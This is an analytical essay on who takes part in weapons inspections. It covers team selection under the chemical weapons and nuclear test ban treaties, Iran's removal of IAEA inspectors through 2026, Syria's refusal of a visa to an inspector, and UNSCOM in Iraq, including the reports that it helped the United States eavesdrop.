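The director-general decides the team's size and members. He must choose them from a special list for challenge inspections, which he draws from the routine inspectors. States can object to inspectors on this list in the same way as on the routine list. No citizen of the requesting or inspected party may be on the team.

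The requesting party can recommend the kinds of expertise the team will need, but it can't ask for particular inspectors. It also can't reject anyone the director-general picks, though one draft AI treaty would give the requesting party that power. The inspected party may have struck people off the list years earlier, so it has more influence over who comes than the requesting party does.

Citizenship is only a rough guide to loyalty. In the workshop's case, the organization employs a chemist from Erehwon who has not been home since its revolution. A citizen of a close American ally can join the team, but the chemist can't, even though he presumably speaks the language and may not want to protect the new government.

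The bar can also deprive the team of expertise. Bernauer's 1990 guide to the negotiations, *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, reports that the United States and the Soviet Union were thought to have by far the largest chemical arsenals and most of the production plants. If Washington had challenged Moscow in the treaty's early years, the bar would have excluded many of the people who knew best what a chemical weapons plant looks like.

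The Secretariat cannot fill the gaps by hiring outsiders for a particular inspection. At the time of the workshop, it recruited no specialists in forensic computing and had few interpreters who knew the technical vocabulary. During a trial inspection in Brazil, none of the inspectors spoke Portuguese. Some spoke Spanish and understood about three quarters of what they heard.

Once the team has arrived, managed access allows the inspected party, in exceptional cases, to admit only individual inspectors to part of a site. Tucker gives the example of one inspector walking through a pilot plant while the rest wait at the door. The annex does not specify who picks that inspector, which matters if only one member of the team would recognize the equipment. The team can refuse the arrangement, but it may then have to spend part of its 84 hours arguing.

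### The observer

The requesting party gets an observer rather than a place on the team. The observer travels to the site, stays in touch with their own embassy and can make recommendations, which the team is free to ignore. The team must keep the observer informed of what it is doing and finding. The inspected party decides how much of the site the observer sees.

Inspectors are international civil servants with a duty to protect confidential information. The observer works only for the requesting party and has no equivalent duty, so the inspected party has reason to be wary. Under Article IX of the convention, the inspected party should accept the observer as a rule, but may refuse. If it refuses, the inspection goes ahead and the final report records the refusal.

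After the inspected party receives notice of the inspection, it can no longer remove inspectors and can turn away only the observer. This late veto is sensible because the team keeps its technical skills without the observer.

Refusing the observer may still weaken the investigation. A government is unlikely to put its best intelligence into a request that 41 other governments will read. The workshop participants expected the observer to give the team further details in confidence, and thought the report should leave these out so that the observer would be willing to share them. Without an observer, the requesting party can still brief officials in The Hague, but it has nobody at the site to react to what the inspectors find.

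In a British trial inspection, the person playing the observer was told to gather intelligence and given a list of things to find out. The hosts responded by confining him to a small room for the whole inspection, and he called a press conference to accuse them of hiding essential information. Tucker concludes that the observer should see enough to certify that the team was thorough, because a hostile observer can damage the credibility of a sound inspection.

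### Why the drafters chose neutral teams

The requesting state might have had a much larger role. According to Bernauer, most Western and socialist governments in the late 1980s saw compliance as mainly a matter between two states. One state would demand an explanation from another, and the Secretariat would carry out the request and pass messages between them. Most of the Group of 21, the non-aligned states at the talks, wanted the organization itself to decide whether a state had broken the treaty.

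The Conference on Disarmament's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Chemical Weapons* (1989) includes a non-binding discussion paper that was closer to the two-state view. It would have required the inspected state to admit the requesting state's representatives along with the inspectors, and to seek the requesting state's agreement if it wanted to offer less than full access. Under the final treaty of 1993, the inspected state can refuse the requesting state's observer, and it negotiates access with the inspection team instead of the requesting state.

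The drafts suggest that negotiators wanted a neutral team because they feared abuse. A note in the Conference on Disarmament report mentions the need to prevent misuse of requests. The United States had proposed that a panel of five states, always including itself and the Soviet Union, decide which requests could go ahead. Most other delegations opposed the panel as discriminatory, but they were coming to accept another American proposal, for inspections at any time and any place with no right of refusal. Under that rule, a state could have inspectors sent to almost any site. If it could also have staffed the team, it could have used an accusation to put its own intelligence officers inside a rival's laboratories. A neutral team removed that opportunity, and probably made it easier for governments to give up the right to refuse visits.

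Excluding the inspected state's citizens protects the requesting state, which would have little faith in a report that found no violation if the accused state's nationals had helped write it. The draft that Bernauer describes also excluded citizens of any third state named in the request as involved, such as a supplier of chemicals. The final text dropped this exclusion, so a citizen of the alleged supplier can serve on the team unless the director-general leaves that person out.

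The negotiators also disagreed about whether a state needed a reason to reject an inspector. One version of the 1989 text allowed a state to reject a challenge inspector only in cases "affecting its national interest". They eventually chose the other version, which required no reason. Someone at the talks had asked for measures against arbitrary refusals, and the treaty limits these mostly by restricting when a state can refuse.

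### Two ways to vote

The Council can stop a challenge inspection under the chemical treaty only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope. This takes 31 of its 41 votes, because the three-quarters majority is of all members, present or not. The Council therefore cannot stop the inspection if eleven members vote against stopping it, abstain or are absent. The requesting and inspected parties cannot vote, but if they sit on the Council, they count toward those eleven.

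Under the CTBT, by contrast, the requesting state would need at least 30 of the Executive Council's 51 members to vote for an inspection within 96 hours of its request. An abstention would have the same effect as a vote against, so 22 members could block the inspection by withholding their support.

Suppose 40 percent of the members of each council favor an inspection, 40 percent oppose it and the rest abstain. The chemical inspection would go ahead because only 16 members voted to stop it, but the nuclear inspection would not, because only 20 voted for it.

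The CTBT's rules on who takes part in an inspection are close to those of the chemical treaty. The director-general selects the team, the same two nationalities are barred, and the inspected party may refuse the requesting party's observer, though the report will mention the refusal. The main difference is the vote, which favors the accused state because it can use the four days to lobby the Council. But if 30 governments had approved an inspection, the accused state would find it harder to dismiss it as harassment by one rival. Nobody knows how the Council would vote, since no inspection can take place until the treaty is in force.

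### Why has no state asked?

The chemical treaty's much easier vote has not led to any inspections. In the five years up to the 2002 workshop, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating the treaty, and Cuba accused the United States over its base at Guantanamo Bay, but neither accuser requested an inspection. In a 2020 student law note, *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Greengarden urged governments to make the first request. No request since then appears to be on the public record.

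Part of the explanation is that a request can expose intelligence. The requesting state has to justify its suspicion to the Council, and what Council members learn tends to reach their governments and then leak. Tucker thought this might be why the United States never followed up its charges against Iran. Governments also worry that the accused state will retaliate with a challenge of its own.

China, Iran and Russia have argued that a state must exhaust consultations before it can request an inspection. The European Union disagrees, and the drafting history supports the EU's view. An early text said that states "shall make every effort" to resolve their doubts first, and the negotiators softened this to "should, whenever possible". Many governments would still take an unannounced challenge as an insult, but consulting first gives the suspected state time to move the evidence.

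The requesting state also risks an inspection that finds nothing. The workshop participants doubted that a violator would let inspectors into a building full of chemical munitions, because refusing to cooperate would harm it less than being caught. They expected inspectors to find, at most, a pattern of suspicious anomalies. An inconclusive report could help a guilty state claim that inspectors had cleared it.

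These worries have grown with time. The participants thought that one or two challenge inspections a year would be healthy, because each would attract less attention. After five years without any, a first inspection would have been a major political event, and governments expected it to expose a clear violation.

Syria was the most prominent case for departing from that practice. On April 7, 2018, a chlorine attack on the town of Douma killed about 43 people. A week later the United States, Britain and France bombed three sites they linked to Syria's chemical weapons program, including a research center at Barzah. The organization's inspectors had visited Barzah twice and reported nothing inconsistent with the treaty. But Syria had more than five weeks to prepare for the first visit, in early 2017, partly because it postponed the inspection on security grounds.

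Greengarden argues that the three governments should have requested a challenge inspection instead. They evidently suspected specific buildings. Videos and witness accounts could support the request without exposing secret sources, and a joint request would spread the risk of retaliation. At least twelve Council members had backed the airstrikes, enough to keep the Council from stopping an inspection. If the inspectors found nothing, the governments could ask again.

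This argument is more persuasive about the request than about the inspection. Greengarden expects Syria to propose a much narrower perimeter, which the annex forbids, but also concedes that Syria might refuse to let the team in, and no vote in The Hague could have prevented that. Videos of an attack also show that someone used chemical weapons, but not what a particular laboratory contains. The disarmament researcher Jean Pascal Zanders, whom Greengarden interviewed, thought that most states wanted to avoid a confrontation and return to business as usual. No one had tried the procedure against the Assad government before it fell in December 2024.

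None of these explanations for the disuse concerns who would be on the team. By 2002, eight countries, including India, Pakistan and the United States, had held trial challenge inspections, some with the organization's staff taking part. Governments seem willing to rehearse the procedure as long as nobody is accused of a violation. The missile treaties also suggest that governments accept inspections more readily when there is no accusation. The United States and Russia inspected each other hundreds of times under annual quotas, and neither had to allege a violation to use its quota. A quota also makes retaliatory inspections pointless, because each side would be inspecting the other anyway.

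The selection rules may still discourage requests a little, because a government that depends on a neutral team has to trust the Secretariat with its intelligence, whereas it could brief its own officers privately. But even if it could send its own officers, it would have to justify the request to the Council, and it would still face retaliation and the chance of an embarrassing report that finds no violation. Giving the requesting state a veto over the team's members would have removed none of these deterrents.

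## What happens when inspected states refuse particular inspectors?

Iran has repeatedly turned away IAEA inspectors since 2006, and most of the public evidence on such refusals comes from its disputes with the agency. The IAEA has not disputed Iran's right to object to inspectors, but the two have argued about whether Iran was using that right in a way that kept the agency from doing its job. Syria's refusal of a single visa and an old complaint about Iraq raise the same question.

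### Iran from 2006 to 2010

In 2006 Iran asked the IAEA to remove Chris Charlier, the Belgian head of its inspection team for Iran, and he stopped working there. In January 2007, a month after the UN Security Council first imposed sanctions over its nuclear program, Iran barred 38 inspectors. The agency said it still had enough approved inspectors to do its work there.

The next refusal involved only two inspectors but caused a more public dispute. Iran objected to them in a letter of June 10, 2010, according to the IAEA's *Inspectors in Iran* (2010). The Security Council had adopted a fourth round of sanctions the day before, but RFE/RL quoted Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization, as saying the reason was an "untruthful" report the two had written on Iran's program in May. The IAEA answered that the report was fully accurate and that it had full confidence in both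 inspectors.

Yukiya Amano, then the IAEA's director general, told the Board of Governors that both inspectors knew the nuclear fuel cycle well and had long experience in Iran. *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano (Excerpts)* shows that he was troubled that Iran kept objecting to people who knew its facilities. He also asked Iran to reconsider its January 2007 decision, according to the Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *IAEA chief calls on Iran to reconsider rejection of inspectors* (2010).

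The Associated Press (2010) reported that Iran had by then banned more than 40 inspectors in four years, and some Western members of the IAEA's Board thought that so many refusals might breach the safeguards agreement. Iran's ambassador to the agency, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, replied that the IAEA was joining in "the political games of certain countries", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA, Iran Clash on Inspections Report*.

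The blog Arms Control Wonk (2010) doubted that Iran had any real complaint about the two inspectors and suggested that Iran was pressing the agency to stop its confidential reports from leaking to the media. If so, the inspectors lost their access because of other people's leaks. Salehi's explanation is more worrying for an inspectorate, because it would mean that Iran had punished the two for what they wrote. Amano's public support may have protected their reputations, but he had no power to send them back.

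### A third of the core team

On September 16, 2023, Iran withdrew its acceptance of several more IAEA inspectors, shortly after rejecting another. They were among the agency's leading experts on enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. A bomb needs uranium enriched to about 90 percent, and Iran was producing it at 60 percent. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said in a statement that Iran had removed about one third of the core group of the agency's most experienced inspectors for the country. He declined to give names or exact numbers, according to Newsday.

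Iranian officials gave more than one reason for excluding the inspectors. Al-Monitor's *IAEA blasts Iran over latest inspector exclusion* (2023) reports that the foreign ministry called the exclusion retaliation for "political abuses" by the United States, France, Germany and Britain. In October Mohammad Eslami, the head of the Atomic Energy Organization, said the inspectors came from three European countries that had behaved harshly toward Iran. He also accused them of having "politically oriented agendas", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Condemns Iran for Failure to Cooperate*.

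The last of these is a charge against individuals, but Iran seems to have chosen which inspectors to exclude by nationality. Dawn (2023) reports that a diplomat in Vienna told reporters Iran had removed every French and German member of the team, which already had no American or British members. The diplomat's account and Eslami's differ on whether two or three countries were involved. In both accounts, Iran responded to the conduct of governments by excluding people who worked for an international organization.

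In the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023), Grossi objected most strongly to linking inspectors to statements by the countries whose nationality they held. He called this "extreme and unjustified" because it made the agency's technical work depend on other states' politics. He accepted that the safeguards agreement let Iran object to inspectors, but he warned Eslami in a letter of October 31 that the sudden loss of so many risked impeding inspections. He cited Article 9(a)(iii) of the agreement, which covers refusals that impede inspections.

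Iran defended itself in a note that the agency circulated as *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023). Iran argued that Article 9(a)(ii) gives it a sovereign right to object to inspectors at any time, and denied that using this right affected inspections, directly or indirectly. The list for Iran still had 119 inspectors, which Iran called "quite a high number", and Iran had just approved eight new ones. Eslami told Grossi that the warning about impeding inspections had no legal basis.

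Iran's figure of 119 and Grossi's one third can both be correct because they refer to different groups. Suppose the full list had 124 names, including a core group of 15, and Iran removed five of those 15. The list would shrink by 4 percent and the core group by a third. Adding eight new inspectors would make the list longer than before, but they would not know the plants as well as the five who had left.

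Inspectors at an enrichment plant need this knowledge to judge whether uranium particles enriched above the expected level could come from an accidental fluctuation in the centrifuges or point to deliberate production. Earlier in 2023, the agency had to assess Iran's explanation for particles enriched to 83.7 percent, well above the 60 percent level. Grossi said it takes a long time to prepare people who can do this work.

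The agency kept inspecting after the withdrawals. In its annual report for 2024, it acknowledged that the withdrawals had affected its ability to verify declared enrichment plants that year, according to a summary in Soldier of the Pen's blog post *IAEA’s Report for 2024 on Safeguards in Iran* (2025). The agency does not appear to have published a count of inspections it canceled or checks it could not make, so outsiders have to rely on its own account of the size of the effect, even though it has an interest in defending its choice of staff. Iran also has an interest in denying any harm.

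### Bargaining over four replacements

In June 2024, the Board asked Iran to take the inspectors back. Eslami replied the same month that Iran's position "will remain as it is". Grossi tried again in Tehran on November 14, and Iran tentatively agreed to consider four additional experienced inspectors.

Western governments said in a joint statement to the Board, the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2024), that four inspectors might not fully make up for the lost expertise. On November 21 the Board passed another resolution against Iran. The agency formally proposed the four inspectors on December 12, and Iran rejected them four days later. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran wrote in its letter that developments before the Board's session had damaged the joint effort.

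In that explanation, Iran objected to the Board's behavior, not to the four candidates. It had treated accepting them as a concession, which it withdrew when the Board criticized Iran anyway. Grossi could propose other candidates, but that would not resolve the objection.

In the same month, Iran agreed to more frequent and more intensive inspections at Fordow, an enrichment plant where it had sharply increased production of uranium enriched to 60 percent. Fordow was one of Iran's most sensitive sites, yet Iran was keeping out some of the inspectors best qualified to work there. The number of inspections would have suggested that cooperation improved that month, because it does not reflect who carried them out.

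### One visa in Syria

The Declaration Assessment Team, a small group within the chemical weapons organization, had been trying since 2014 to resolve gaps in Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons. From April 2021, the Assad government held up the whole team by refusing a visa to its lead technical expert, who had traveled to Syria for years.

The organization would not send the team without the expert, so the next round of talks in Damascus didn't take place. In January 2023, about 21 months after the refusal began, a reduced team made a short visit with a limited agenda. Other teams from the organization entered Syria during those months, which suggests that the government was specifically blocking the team whose job was to ask what was missing from its declaration.

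The organization could have avoided much of the delay by dropping the expert from the team, but that would have shown the government and the remaining members that the government could remove whoever asked the hardest questions. The IAEA made the opposite choice in Iran in 2023 and kept working with the inspectors it had left. Stopping would have done more harm there, because Iran was enriching uranium every day and a gap in the measurements would have been hard to repair. The team in Syria was mostly reconstructing past activity from documents, samples and interviews. That work could wait more easily, although waiting also gave the government time to destroy evidence.

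After the Assad government fell in December 2024, the new authorities let inspectors return. At that point, 19 of the 26 issues that the assessment team had raised were still open. The organization said in 2025 that more than 100 sites might have been connected with the chemical weapons program, compared with the 27 that the old government had declared. Inspectors have since visited some of the undeclared sites, taken samples and talked to people who worked in the program.

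These findings support the organization's suspicions about the declaration, but they don't show that the visa refusal kept the sites hidden. The expert had worked on Syria for about seven years before the refusal, and the government had concealed the sites then too. The visa dispute delayed an investigation that was already struggling because the state controlled the records, the witnesses and the buildings.

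### Did Iraq choose inspectors by nationality?

After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak research reactor in June 1981, critics of the IAEA charged that Iraq had accepted inspectors of only a few nationalities. One critic, Roger Richter, was an American who had resigned from the inspectorate and testified to the US Senate that IAEA safeguards could not have stopped Iraq from making plutonium.

The charge about nationalities is plausible, since a state that can refuse anyone without giving a reason can easily refuse everyone from certain countries. But the IAEA does not routinely publish which inspectors each state has accepted or rejected, so it is hard to confirm the charge or to establish how common such restrictions have been elsewhere. The absence of Americans and Britons from the Iran team before September 2023 suggests that such restrictions did not end with Iraq, although it doesn't alone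 prove that Iran had refused them.

Even if the charge is true, the restriction probably made little difference before the bombing. Osirak had not started operating, so it had produced no plutonium for inspectors to find. They mainly had to check the fresh fuel France had supplied, which an inspector of any nationality could count. The choice of inspectors would have mattered more once the reactor was running, because they would then have had to notice signs that somebody was irradiating undeclared uranium between visits.

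Another weakness was that inspectors in the 1980s had no routine access to buildings Iraq had not declared. After the 1991 war, investigators learned that Iraq had pursued nuclear weapons in such buildings during the 1980s, some of them at the same complex the inspectors visited. A team with more nationalities would have been more credible and might have asked better questions, but it would have visited the same declared rooms.

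### When a state keeps everyone out

The dispute over which inspectors could work in Iran became much less important in June 2025. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities between June 13 and June 24, and the United States bombed three of them on June 22. The IAEA halted inspections when the attacks began and withdrew all its inspectors by the end of the month for their safety, according to its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). On July 2, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

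In September, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspectors would return to all declared sites, including the damaged ones. Inspectors went back to undamaged facilities that autumn, but on November 20 the Board passed a resolution demanding more information, and that day Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated. PBS News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* reported that by late February 2026, Iran had given inspectors access to undamaged facilities at least once since the June attacks. Iran had not let them into the bombed ones.

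The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026, and the agency stopped its work a second time. Since then it has inspected only the Bushehr nuclear power plant, in June, September and October. In its November 13 report, the agency said Iran had refused access to every other facility it had asked to visit in the latest reporting period (Persian version in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت*, 2026). The June 2025 attacks had left 13 of Iran's 22 declared nuclear facilities undamaged, so the refusals also covered facilities that those attacks had not damaged.

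The agency estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent when the first attacks began. It had verified 432.9 kilograms and calculated the rest from operating records. It can no longer confirm where any of the material is. In February 2026 satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels near Isfahan where Iran had stored some of it, and Iran did not grant the agency's request to check. The agency also doesn't know the exact location of a fourth enrichment plant that Iran has declared at Isfahan.

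The agency found that it cannot rule out that Iran has diverted uranium to a weapon, though none of this proves that Iran has done so. The agency reported far smaller losses after the refusals of 2010 and 2023, when it complained that inspections were less effective but could still enter the plants and measure what was there.

### Could inspection help the next attacker?

Iran told the IAEA in February 2026 that attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Press TV, an Iranian state outlet, reported in *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026) that Eslami demanded a new protocol for wartime inspections before anyone could visit the damaged sites. In a letter of November 3, Iran cited President Trump's public threats to strike its nuclear facilities again. Iranian officials have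 also argued that inspection findings could reach states that might attack the country.

The last argument has some force because of who receives the agency's reports. In its resolution of November 2025, the Board asked Grossi to report to it on the locations, quantities and enrichment levels of Iran's uranium. He sends the same reports to the Security Council, where the United States is a permanent member. An attacking government could therefore learn from an honest report whether the tunnels at Isfahan were worth bombing. Other governments might learn this through the press, since journalists regularly obtain the agency's confidential reports.

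Even if Iran removed every French, German, British and American national from the team, the remaining inspectors' report would still go to the American, British and French governments. The right to object to inspectors protects a state from individuals who might pass on secrets privately, but not from the inspectorate's official duty to report its findings to its member states.

The United States, Britain, France and Germany responded in a joint statement to the Board in September, the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026). They accepted that safety concerns had disrupted inspections, but cited the agency's view that no technical or nuclear safety reason now kept inspectors out. They also insisted that Iran may not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. Grossi has taken the same legal position.

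The four governments' reply is stronger on the law than on the practical worry. They addressed whether the buildings were safe to enter but not whether a description of them would help an air force, and one of the four had bombed the sites. Iran's argument, though, has no obvious limit. Almost any accurate account of a nuclear program could help an attacker, so a state could use this reasoning to end inspections whenever it faced a credible threat, which is also when other governments most want to know what it is doing.

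Iran reported four attacks on the Bushehr site in March and April 2026, and satellite images showed damage to a structure about 350 metres from the reactor, but Iran still admitted inspectors in June. Physical danger therefore can't fully explain which sites are open. Bushehr runs on low-enriched fuel from Russia, and a description of it would reveal little about the missing uranium enriched to 60 percent. Opening Bushehr is equally consistent with Iran's stated fear of exposing targets and with an attempt to hide the uranium.

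Grossi has proposed gradual technical steps and offered to take Iran's legitimate security concerns into account. He told the Security Council on October 27 that a revised version of the Cairo agreement could help with the damaged sites. In mid-November Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, ruled out access to those sites until the war ended for good and Iran's conditions were met, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026). The agency can do little to meet the second condition, because Iran's demands are on the United States.

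The Board had referred Iran to the Security Council in September, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. A week later, Eslami could not enter Austria for the agency's annual conference, according to Israel National News' *US blocks Iran nuclear chief from IAEA meeting in Vienna*. He was under a UN travel ban, and the United States had opposed an exemption. Iran called this a sign that the agency had become politicized. Eslami is an official, not an inspector, but his exclusion gave Iran another grievance to raise in response to complaints about the inspectors it had excluded.

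### How much a refusal reveals

Iran's refusals have followed political pressure closely. It barred the 38 inspectors a month after the first UN sanctions, and objected to two more the day after the fourth round. It rejected the four replacements within a month of a Board resolution, and ended the Cairo agreement on the day of another. Iran had an obvious political motive to retaliate each time, so each refusal is weaker evidence that it had something new to hide.

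The more often states refuse inspectors in protest, the weaker a refusal is as evidence of a hidden violation. Suppose, for illustration, that governments hiding a violation remove experienced inspectors in six crises out of ten, and that honest but angry governments do so in four. A removal then multiplies the odds of a hidden violation by 1.5. If honest governments did so in only one crisis out of ten, a removal would multiply the odds by six.

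Refusing all access would normally be much more suspicious, but the attacks on Iran have made that harder to interpret too. A government that had moved its uranium to a secret workshop would keep inspectors away from the tunnels, but so might one that had left it there and feared another air raid. Other states have to prepare for the first possibility even though they cannot rule out the second.

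Which inspectors a state refuses is more informative than the fact that it refuses some. Iran's removal of enrichment specialists in 2023 did more damage than removing the same number of inspectors at random would have, and Syria refused a visa to the lead expert of the team examining its declaration. Still, a state that fears spying would also want to exclude the most knowledgeable people. And if Iran did select by nationality in 2023, it may have removed a third of the agency's core experts without considering their skills.

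Missed violations are the hardest effect to measure. Nobody knows what the inspectors Iran removed in 2023 would have noticed at Natanz or Fordow in the 21 months before the bombing began. Syria is the closest to a test case, because a change of government opened its sites, but even there the main concealment began before the refusal.

The public cases are also an unusual sample. They come mostly from states already in serious disputes with an inspectorate, and the refusals became known because one side wanted to complain. When a government quietly objects to someone it suspects of spying and accepts a replacement the next month, there is little public record. If most refusals are like this, the right to object causes much less trouble than the cases of Iran and Syria suggest.

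## What happened in Iraq when the inspected state had no veto?

Iraq had no right to remove the inspectors who arrived after the 1991 Gulf War, whereas Iran's safeguards agreement let it remove IAEA inspectors. The UN Security Council made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire and created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with a range above 150 kilometers. It left the nuclear program to the IAEA.

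### An inspectorate that chose its own people

Iraq accepted the terms in an exchange of letters in May 1991 (United Nations, 1991). It agreed to issue visas quickly and to let UNSCOM's staff go anywhere in the country without notice. The names of UNSCOM's experts "shall be communicated to the Government", but the letters give the government no way to object to them. Before each inspection, Iraq was entitled only to the chief inspector's name and an estimate of the team's size. A state facing a chemical weapons inspection, by contrast, gets the name of everyone on the team.

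The Council approved UNSCOM's long-term monitoring plan that October. The plan required Iraq to "accept unconditionally the inspectors and all other personnel designated by the Special Commission", according to the United Nations chronology *UNSCOM*. Iraq called this unlawful and rejected the plan until November 1993. But the Council was acting under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it bind a state without its agreement. Iraq could not lawfully refuse a visit either, because its acceptance of the ceasefire terms covered the inspections, the individual visits and the inspectors.

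UNSCOM's executive chairman was first Rolf Ekeus, a Swede, and from 1997 Richard Butler, an Australian. UNSCOM decided whom to send, but its founders had expected the work to take six months to a year and gave it a staff of only 20 to 25. It therefore depended heavily on experts lent by governments, which mostly kept paying their salaries. Graham Pearson's article in the UNIDIR journal describes missions of a few to more than fifty people, mostly experts on loan for that one trip. Borrowing experts gave UNSCOM skills it could not have built up in a few months, but the chief inspectors kept changing, and Iraq exploited the lack of continuity to withhold information.

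### What the borrowed experts found

In early 1999 a Security Council panel chaired by the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim reviewed the results. According to its report, *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels Established* (Amorim, 1999), UNSCOM destroyed or otherwise accounted for 817 of the 819 banned missiles Iraq had imported. UNSCOM also disposed of more than 88,000 filled and empty chemical munitions, over 600 tonnes of chemical agents and about 4,000 tonnes of the ingredients for making them. The IAEA had removed all of Iraq's weapon-usable nuclear material by February 1994 and saw no indication that Iraq had built a bomb.

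It was harder to establish that nothing was left. Inspectors tried to draw up a material balance, which compares what Iraq had made with what it had used, lost or destroyed. Iraq declared that it had produced 3,850 tons of chemical agents, used 2,870 tons by 1988, and lost another 290 tons to waste or fires in the bombing. UNSCOM supervised the destruction of the other 690 tons. These figures add up, but inspectors had verified only the 690 tons, or 18 percent of the total. In July 1998 they found an Iraqi air force record of bombs dropped that contradicted Iraq's declarations. They managed to take notes, and Iraq called the document irrelevant.

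The biological program is the best example of what specialists could contribute. Iraq at first admitted only to a little research. By early 1995 UNSCOM had evidence that Iraq had bought 39 tons of growth media, the nutrients used to culture bacteria, along with filling machines and a spray dryer. On July 1 Iraq conceded that it had produced biological agents for offensive use but still denied putting them in weapons. In August Hussein Kamel, the general who had run the weapons programs, left for Jordan. Iraq then admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads. It also directed Ekeus to a farm where a locked chicken coop held more than half a million pages of documents, most of them about the nuclear program.

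The inspectors had uncovered much of the program themselves, but Iraq admitted to the weapons after a defection. Later work depended more clearly on technical skill. In 1998 UNSCOM dug up warheads that Iraq had destroyed in secret. Laboratory tests showed that at least seven had contained anthrax, though Iraq had declared five. Others bore traces of the nerve agent VX, which Iraq insisted it had never put in a weapon.

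### Iraq excludes the Americans anyway

On October 29, 1997, Deputy Prime Minister Tariq Aziz announced that Iraq would no longer accept Americans working for UNSCOM. Iraq's UN ambassador, Nizar Hamdoon, blamed them for delays and said Iraq was acting "out of frustration", according to IPS. The UN embargo would remain until the inspectors confirmed that Iraq had disarmed, so every open question in their reports could prolong it.

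The Security Council condemned the decision on November 12 and restricted the travel of the Iraqi officials responsible. The next day Iraq ordered the Americans to leave immediately. Butler then withdrew most of the remaining staff, according to the United Nations chronology, so Iraq did not get the American-free inspections it wanted. The whole team, including the Americans, returned about a week later after Russia mediated. In January 1998 Iraq blocked a team under Scott Ritter, an American, and complained that it had too many Americans and Britons.

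A government that controls its borders can keep inspectors out with or without a legal right to do so. The right mainly affects how other states can respond. When Iran removed a third of the IAEA's core team in 2023, the agency had to concede that Iran was entitled to object to inspectors. Iraq broke a binding obligation when it excluded inspectors, so the Security Council could punish it within two weeks without first showing that the exclusions had harmed the inspections.

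The next dispute was over buildings that Iraq called presidential sites. As the United States built up its forces in the Gulf, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan negotiated a settlement in Baghdad in February 1998. It allowed inspectors to enter eight of these sites, accompanied by senior diplomats whom Annan appointed. UNSCOM and the IAEA still supplied the experts. The diplomats were there largely to reassure Iraq that the inspectors would respect its dignity and sovereignty, whereas an observer under the chemical weapons treaty reassures the state that requested the inspection.

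The visits took place from March 26 to April 3. Iraq had had a month to clear out the buildings, so finding nothing there proved little. The settlement did not last. Iraq stopped the inspections on August 5 and the monitoring of known sites on October 31. The remaining inspectors left in mid-December, just before American and British aircraft bombed Iraq.

### What Washington admitted, and what it did not

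On January 6, 1999, Gellman (1999) reported in the Washington Post that UNSCOM had helped the United States eavesdrop on the Iraqi leadership. The Boston Globe published a similar story the same day. The Clinton administration confirmed part of this, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. At UNSCOM's request, the United States had installed equipment in Iraq to intercept the coded radio messages of the security services that were hiding weapons. It gave Butler and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer, the parts of the messages that concerned weapons and kept the rest. A Post article of January 8, reposted to a mailing list in Klevnas's *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*, adds that the monitoring went on intermittently for nearly three years.

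American officials argued that Iraq was to blame for this, because the same services guarded both Saddam Hussein and the weapons. That is a fair explanation of how the United States came to collect the additional material, but in giving it, the officials conceded that a disarmament operation had produced intelligence on the regime's inner circle. According to the newspaper reports, this intelligence helped the United States choose targets for the December bombing, but the administration did not confirm that.

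Butler denied the main claims in the reports. "We have never conducted spying for anybody," he said, according to Global Policy Forum. The Post had attributed its story to confidants of Annan who said he had convincing evidence that UNSCOM had assisted American intelligence. Annan's spokesman rejected that description of his views and said he had no evidence of it at all. Time reported that American officials suspected Annan's staff of leaking the story to get rid of Butler, whose confrontational approach to Iraq Annan disliked. If so, the leakers had a motive to exaggerate UNSCOM's role, but that would not affect what the US government itself confirmed.

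On March 2, Gellman reported a more serious allegation, that American intelligence services had also placed agents and equipment in the inspection teams without UNSCOM's knowledge. UNSCOM's cameras at Iraqi factories transmitted pictures to its Baghdad office. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* reports that, according to the Post's sources, the American technicians who installed the transmission system in 1996 had hidden antennas in it to pick up Iraqi military communications, which had nothing to do with banned weapons. The White House and the State Department refused to comment directly, and Annan, Butler and Ekeus said they had known of no such operation. Ritter, who had left UNSCOM and was about to publish a book, claimed that the CIA had worked closely with it as early as 1992.

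A right to object to inspectors would have protected Iraq only partly. It could have kept out the American technicians and made the alleged secret operation harder. But UNSCOM had asked for the eavesdropping that Washington admitted. Someone of another nationality, on a UN contract and loyal to the UN, could have operated the equipment, and the United States could still have kept the surplus recordings. Preventing that would have required a rule about who receives the information.

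### UNMOVIC's new rules

Amorim's panel recommended that the UN employ inspectors directly where possible, recruit from more countries and train staff to respect national sensitivities. It also recommended that intelligence flow only from governments to the inspectorate, apart from discussion needed to clarify it.

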